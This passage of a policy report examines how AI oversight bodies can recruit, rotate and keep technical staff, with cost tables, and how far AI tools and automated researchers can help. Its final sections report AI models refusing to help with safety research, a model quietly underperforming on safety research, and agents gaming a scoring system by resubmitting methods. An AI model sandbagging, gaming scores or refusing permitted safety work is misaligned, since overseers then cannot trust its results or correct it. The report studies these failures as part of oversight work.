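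A fellowship pays people to learn the work before they apply for permanent posts. Wallich now manages the relaunch of the Astra Fellowship, which trains AI safety researchers at the nonprofit Constellation Institute. American supporters of CAISSI want Congress to create a foundation that could accept private money for similar programs. AISI has instead spent more than £27 million on grants to over 60 outside research teams, or about £450,000 per team.

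These programs enlarge the pool of people that every oversight body recruits from, which pay rises cannot do. They are most likely to fail because the best fellows take jobs at AI companies, so a fellowship should be judged by how many of its fellows are doing oversight work three years later.

### Ways to keep knowledge current

**Short terms with a planned return to industry.** AISI already relies on temporary appointments. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people AISI appointed at senior rates in 2025, each with a 24-month approval. The practice goes back at least to 2024, when the *Response* from DSIT, AISI's parent department, described short-term AISI appointments for skills the civil service lacked.

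The United States is trying this on a larger scale with Tech Force, a program announced in December 2025 that plans cohorts of 1,000 people who spend one or two years in technical government jobs. It drew over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. The America First Policy Institute suggests that Congress pay $50 million to cover a third of the salaries, which implies an average salary of about $150,000. The institute also proposes a part-time reserve whose members would work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their company jobs.

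Recruits on short terms bring recent knowledge and do not have to give up an industry career. Short terms fail when the job takes long to learn. A recruit on a two-year term who needs 18 months to qualify works independently for only six months, compared with 18 months for one who qualifies in six. Britain has also used short terms for jobs that people ought to hold for longer. The 15 appointees included AISI's heads of testing and alignment and its chief information security officer. They may well stay longer through a renewal or an open competition, but a custodian should not rely on that for its security chief.

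A specialist on secondment works for the custodian but keeps her job at her usual employer. An existing program lets American agencies borrow people from universities and nonprofits and share the cost. It excludes companies, but the Pentagon has a separate exchange with industry that Congress could widen.

Britain's competition regulator set a useful precedent in 2025, when it borrowed 12 lawyers from private firms for five to eight months each, according to the Civil Service Commission's list. Secondments can be cheap, especially if the home employer pays part of the salary, but then the secondee has a strong reason to consider how her employer will see her work. A secondee from an AI developer should not test her own company's models or see a competitor's secrets. If few developers lead the field, those two rules leave her little to do except work on general methods. Academics and staff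 from evaluation nonprofits are easier to place.

**Research with computing power and early access.** Staff learn what current models can do by running experiments on them. AISI gives researchers pre-release models, ample computing power, freedom to publish, and five days a year for learning. Its red team develops new attacks on safeguards. This is the only option that updates the knowledge of people who stay. It probably also attracts many of them, since few jobs outside AI companies offer the same access.

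An AI oversight body has to budget for continually rebuilding its tests. IFP assumes that the American center could build its main tests early, use them for many years and move the engineers to other work. That seems optimistic for tests of advanced models, which may be out of date within a year or two. If the tests need constant replacement, a budget of $84 million is too low. IFP's formula also leaves only about $6 million of that for computing, so the center would have to borrow capacity from other agencies for any large experiment.

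AISI could also lose its early access to models. It has no legal power to demand them, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026 the White House asked companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and access resumed 17 days later. An interruption that short does little harm to the staff's knowledge, but a year-long one could leave AISI paying researchers to study models the companies had already replaced.

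A custodian can commission work from outside evaluators such as METR, which gives it access to specialists without employing them and lets it change suppliers as the field moves. IFP allows about 10% on top of staff costs for contracts and grants. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help set standards for evaluation firms, and Britain's accreditation service could then certify the firms. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, already makes this easier because several national institutes and independent evaluators use it and can rerun one another's tests.

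But evaluators recruit from the same small pool, so a contract may only move a specialist from one public-interest employer to another. The custodian also needs staff who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. Japan's former nuclear regulator lacked such staff.

### Do short terms weaken memory and independence?

Critics of short terms can fairly say that new recruits know what the companies did last year but not what the custodian did three years ago, so they may repeat a failed experiment or accept an assurance that a company has broken before. They may also be lenient with a former employer or a company they hope will hire them next.

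The independence problem already affects British science funding. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, the chair of the research funding agency ARIA, who had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep his public post. The committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) calls this "a clear conflict of interest" and asks whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to solve. Clifford's case is more extreme than a planned return to industry because he meant to hold both jobs at once, an arrangement the proposed American reserve would make routine.

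A ban on returning to AI companies, like the no-return rule proposed for Japan's nuclear officials, would protect independence, but it would also end most short-term recruitment because these specialists work at those companies. American ethics rules are less restrictive, requiring officials to sell most of their shares in companies their work could affect. This removes a conflict of interest but also deters recruits, especially those with valuable stock in a private company.

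A custodian could let staff move to and from AI developers but restrict what they work on. New staff would not assess a former employer's models for their first two years. Anyone who began job talks with a company would declare them the same day and stop any work concerning that company. Leavers would get three months' paid leave before joining a developer, which costs £27,500 for someone on £110,000. A permanent member of staff would have to check the evidence for every finding about a company before signing it off.

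Under these rules, if three companies lead the field, a tester who came from one and is discussing a job with another could work only on the third. And no rule can stop her from hoping, before any talks begin, that a company will hire her later. Requiring a permanent staff member's signature is the best protection against this, provided that permanent staff know enough to disagree with her.

Long service does not guarantee independence. A career official whose access to models depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to go easy on it, even if she never wants to work there. AISI's lack of legal powers may therefore threaten its independence more than its two-year appointments do. However, an oversight body with only short-term staff would almost certainly lose its institutional memory.

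### A staffing plan for 100 specialists

The plan below is for a body with AISI's pay and budget. It has a long-serving core of 40 people and 60 specialists who rotate. Statisticians, incident investigators, security staff and senior reviewers of companies' safety cases are in the core because their skills stay useful for a long time. The engineers who maintain the testing software are also in the core. The rotating specialists build tests, attack safeguards and study how companies train their models.

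The length of the rotating term depends on how fast people learn and how well they stay current. The scores in the next table come from the earlier turnover model, with a decay rate of 0.5 and six months to qualify.

| Term | Score if staff learn nothing new | Score if they keep up with half of the changes | Recruits needed each year for 60 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.34 | 0.41 | 60 |
| 2 years | 0.41 | 0.55 | 30 |
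| 3 years | 0.37 | 0.55 | 20 |
| 4 years | 0.32 | 0.51 | 15 |

Two-year terms are best if specialists stop learning once they join. If doing research keeps them even half current, three-year terms work just as well and require a third fewer recruits. The plan therefore sets three-year terms and gives every specialist, including core staff, one day a week to experiment on new models.

Each year 20 rotating specialists finish their terms. Start dates are spread evenly so that no team loses everyone at once. If 8% of the core staff leave each year, about 3 of the 20 specialists replace them, and the other 17 go back to industry or universities. The custodian can therefore watch these specialists work for three years before choosing which ones to keep permanently.

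A rotating specialist who joins the core spends another year learning duties such as leading an investigation. At any time, about 10 rotating recruits and 3 core members are still learning, which leaves 87 people qualified. Two core members cover each critical subject. Rotating specialists work beside their successors for their last two months, and core members do so for their last six. Thirty former staff return for ten days a year to answer questions and take part in exercises, much as the Chiles Commission proposed for retired weapons scientists.

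| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 40 core staff at £130,000, plus pension contributions | £6.06 million |
| 60 rotating specialists at £110,000, plus pension contributions | £7.67 million |
| Extra £50,000 a year for each core member, payable only after every three years of service | £2.00 million |
| Overlap between leavers and successors | £0.65 million |
| Three months' paid leave for those who leave | £0.57 million |
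| 30 former staff for ten days each, at £1,000 a day | £0.30 million |
| Total, before payroll taxes | £17.25 million |

The plan would cost about 26% of AISI's £66 million budget. Everything beyond ordinary pay and pensions would cost £3.5 million, while closing half the pay gap for all 100 people would cost £13 million. CAISI could not copy the plan with its present $10 million. In the same proportions, that money would pay for 11 core staff and 17 rotating specialists, with nothing left for computing.

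The extra £50,000 is the most doubtful item. It closes only about a fifth of the gap between a core member's pay and the company median, and nobody has tested whether that is enough to keep people. If core attrition were 24% instead of 8%, about 10 people would leave each year, and half of the specialists finishing a term would have to stay on to replace them. In that case, the custodian should pay the core more and accept a smaller rotating group.

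Recruitment could also fail. If only 15 suitable people applied each year, the rotating group would shrink to 45 within three years. Longer terms would fill the empty posts, though the specialists' knowledge would be slightly less current. Lowering the hiring standard would be worse, because rotating specialists have only six months to learn the job.

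## Using AI systems to store or replace expertise

A regulator or AI custodian that cannot keep enough specialists may try to give some of their work to AI. It could use AI to search its archive, draft and check routine documents, or make expert judgments. Nuclear institutions already use AI for searching and drafting. NRC's *How We Are Using AI* states that the agency's tools do not replace professional judgment, though a search result or first draft can still influence what an expert decides.

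### Searching the archive

The Los Alamos National Laboratory project to index old weapons documents has produced a chatbot called Terrier. When a researcher asks about weapons design or production, Terrier returns results from documents that address the question. The laboratory contrasts this with chatbots that compose a general answer. The researcher can then read the original documents, which makes mistakes easier to catch. The laboratory plans to add more collections but gives no figures for how often Terrier finds the right document or how much time it saves.

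The NRC used AI to improve the search engine for its document system, ADAMS, and opened a public version in January 2025, according to NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About AI*. Later that year it gave staff SimplifAI, its first internal AI tool. One stated purpose of SimplifAI is to capture institutional knowledge and so reduce the harm from staff attrition. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reports the launch of an assistant that industry bodies helped develop for the commercial plants the NRC regulates.

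The main danger with search is that nobody notices when the tool misses a document. An institution could measure how often this happens by asking veterans for 100 questions whose answers they know are in the archive, then counting how many answers the tool finds. It would have to do this before the veterans leave.

### Drafting and checking routine work

NRC staff use SimplifAI when a company applies for a power uprate, which is permission to run an existing reactor at higher output. The review covers about 120 technical areas and involves 17 branches of the agency. Nakanishi explains in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* that project managers use the tool to summarize the plant and check that the application contains every required element. The tool can also sort the technical sections into three groups, using the agency's guidance on grading its reviews, and give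 a reason for each choice. Sorting is closer to expert judgment than the other tasks, because a badly sorted section could get too little attention.

Technical reviewers have been testing prompts on current applications, for example to compare them with precedents and past NRC questions. Nakanishi, an NRC branch chief, says the AI works best on documents that staff have carefully selected and that a person must stay involved, but he gives no error rate. The NRC has also piloted its tool on an application for a uranium enrichment plant. In January 2026, it had not yet deployed ChatGPT or Gemini, and it planned wider use in licensing and inspections for the year ahead.

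The published time savings are mostly estimates. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) demonstrated a tool with two national laboratories, Microsoft and the company Everstar. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Demonstrates AI Tool to Accelerate Nuclear Reactor Licensing* reports that the tool converted a safety analysis into licensing content in one day, a job that normally takes weeks. Nuclear Engineering International adds that the tool identified missing information and cites a projection that AI could cut both drafting and review times by up to half.

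A one-day draft saves little time if engineers then spend weeks finding its mistakes. *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing*, from the American Nuclear Society, lists a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies as one of the next steps, so this work was still unfinished.

*AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) claims the largest saving, with a review taking 15 months and costing $28 million instead of seven years and $500 million. AI agents would handle the exchanges between company and regulator that do not hold up a decision. The project analyzed more than 1,200 documents on advanced reactors and put 95% of exchanges in this category. The figures appear to be estimates rather than results from a completed review. It is also hard to tell in advance which exchanges belong to the other 5%, since a reviewer can uncover a serious flaw by asking a question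 that looked routine.

All these plans assume that enough qualified people remain to check the output. In October 2026 an Agriculture Department official said budget cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal access and continuous monitoring. An NNSA official at the same event said his agency used only specific models so that it could trust their output. The NRC has kept human review, but it is adopting these tools just after a wave of staff departures.

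### Can an AI system hold tacit knowledge?

Jason Kritter, whose division at Los Alamos runs the archive, writes that some lessons "can't be found in manuals or databases" and that people have to pass them on deliberately. If he is right, an AI system trained on the archive will lack them. But experts also leave records of their decisions, and an AI system might learn from those records even if nobody wrote down the reasons.

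Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, tested this idea on academic publishing. They trained AI models on short descriptions of research ideas, each labeled with the standing of the journal that published the work. The models then sorted new ideas into four tiers. In management research, the best trained model was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% for a majority vote of journal editors and board members and 25% for random guessing.

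Leading general-purpose models averaged only 31.1%, even with written instructions based on expert advice. The trained models had seen 4,479 examples with no reasons given. They therefore learned something from the examples that was not in the instructions, which is good evidence that AI can recover some tacit judgment from a record of decisions.

The result may not carry over to nuclear work. The editors had to judge without the methods and results they would normally read, and each idea got only about three expert ratings. The models predicted where a paper appeared, a rough proxy for its quality, and may partly have learned what is fashionable in top journals. A model trained on NRC decisions would likewise learn what the agency approved, including any mistakes not yet discovered. Nuclear institutions also have fewer decisions to train a model on. Gong and colleagues used about four times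 as many examples for management research alone as there have been American nuclear tests.

Simulations could supply millions of extra cases, but a model trained on them would pick up their errors. An AI system trained only on Livermore's early laser fusion simulations, for example, would presumably have made the same overly optimistic predictions.

Fogbank is the clearest case against relying on records, because the original workers did not know everything that mattered, and no AI system could have found what they didn't know in their notes. Future records may be better. MacInnes reports that Livermore's director hopes to keep a complete digital history of how each weapon part was made and inspected, and to have AI help decide whether the part is acceptable. This is still only a plan, but such a history could preserve a measurement decades before anyone knows that it matters.

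A regulator could test how much of its experts' judgment the archive contains:

1. Outside engineers plant 300 faults in copies of old applications.
2. One group of veterans goes through the faults and marks those that no guidance or past case would have led a reader to find. The engineers adjust the set until about half are of this kind.
3. A second group of veterans, a group of recruits with a search tool, and an AI system trained on the archive all look for the faults without seeing the marks.

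If the AI system matched the veterans on both the documented and the undocumented faults, the archive would contain most of the judgment this task needs. If it matched them only on the documented faults, the records would lack the rest of their skill. The recruits' results would show whether the AI system adds anything beyond a good search tool.

The organizers would need about 150 faults of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap between 75% and 60% accuracy. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a smaller precedent in biology, in which OpenAI has models predict whether experiments will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results. Weapons laboratories could run the same kind of test on subcritical experiments, but at three a year they would need 50 years to reach 150.

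### Do experts lose skill when they rely on AI?

The best evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. A study by Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers, comparing the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it with those they did without AI in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

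In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI after exposure | Colonoscopies without AI, before and after |
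|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% | 795 and 648 |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 1,075 and 1,045 |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 678 and 476 |

The Polish drop is large and unlikely to be due to chance alone (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). But the study was not randomized, so the doctors may have seen different kinds of patients in the second period, or the season may have made a difference.

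Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill in either group. Their estimate for the experienced doctors is consistent with a modest decline, but not with one as large as the Polish study's central estimate. AI had not improved these doctors' detection rates, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but they kept no clear benefit afterward once the analysis adjusted for differences between patients. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

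Deskilling is therefore a reasonable worry, but the evidence for it is thin, and nobody seems to have measured it among nuclear reviewers. They could be more vulnerable than these doctors because they handle far fewer cases. Recruits may be the most exposed, because reading old files, though tedious, is how a new reviewer learns what a normal application looks like. NRC's *FY26 AI Strategic Plan* includes document review among the tasks the agency hopes to automate, to give staff more time for inspection and research.

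A regulator can protect its reviewers' skills with fairly little extra work. Reviewers could write down their own conclusions before they see the AI's, and do perhaps one review in ten without the AI. Managers could then compare these conclusions with the AI's, which would also show how often the AI is wrong.

### Can AI researchers keep a custodian current?

If AI systems speed up AI development, the hope is that a custodian overseeing it could keep pace by using AI systems to do research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines a similar question about alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

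*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to fix ten known failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes and receive a score based on three to five public tests. The score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve the result on every test to score above zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

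For every failure, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas about seven of the failures from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. They did no better when they started from a human idea.

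The comparison gave the agents an advantage. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the result as a direct contest. The result is still strong evidence that AI can do useful safety research when a good test already exists.

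A custodian often has no such test. Its staff have to notice new kinds of failure, and Chen and colleagues point out that their agents have nothing to optimize until somebody builds a benchmark. The method depends on quick experiments, so it would work less well on problems that appear only after days of use. AI researchers also can't tell a custodian what a company has redacted.

Choosing what to study is harder to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how often AI models agree with experienced researchers about which of two safety research proposals is better. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and each model's margin of error was about 10 percentage points, so most models did not clearly beat chance.

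The human figure also needs some caution because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that the researchers had scored clearly differently and felt confident about after discussion. Before discussion, agreement was only 53%. TASTE therefore measures whether models share experts' clearest preferences, not whether the preferred proposals would succeed. The best model scored 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions, so the gap may close. Training on recorded choices helped a lot in publishing, but safety researchers have far fewer choices on record, and old ones may soon be out of date.

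Other recent results also suggest that AI systems' judgment lags behind their execution. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI research proposals with papers that researchers later published, and expert reviewers rated the proposals furthest behind the papers on chance of success. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

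A custodian that uses AI systems as researchers also has to know whether they are working at full ability. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models, though two older Claude models often refused to help with the research. According to SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026), OpenAI has since reported that one of its models did worse on safety research without saying so.

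### The skills people must keep

AI research is cheap to produce, so most of the human effort would go into checking it. Chen and colleagues report a cost of $4 an hour for each agent, so five agents cost at most $960 for 48 hours, excluding the computers that train the models. Checking the 150 methods would cost $22,500 if a reviewer paid $150 an hour spent one hour on each.

Checking a random sample would not be enough. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance. At that rate, a random sample of 15 attempts would include a cheating attempt less than a third of the time. A custodian should therefore concentrate its checks on the few methods it might rely on. Its staff need to be able to read the code, rerun the experiment and design a test that the agents have not seen. They should not leave this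 to another copy of the same model, which could miss the same problems.

Staff also have to decide which dangers to study. They need to recognize a new failure in a model's behavior before a benchmark for it exists, and judge which proposals deserve scarce computing power. Evidence from TASTE suggests that AI models cannot yet take over these decisions. People must also keep the skills of the custodian's long-serving core staff, such as investigating incidents and judging safety cases.

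Staff will lose all of these skills without practice. The staffing plan reserves one day a week for experiments, and staff should design and run some of these without AI help. A custodian also needs people who can continue the work if a company withdraws its models, since its AI researchers will most likely come from the companies it oversees.
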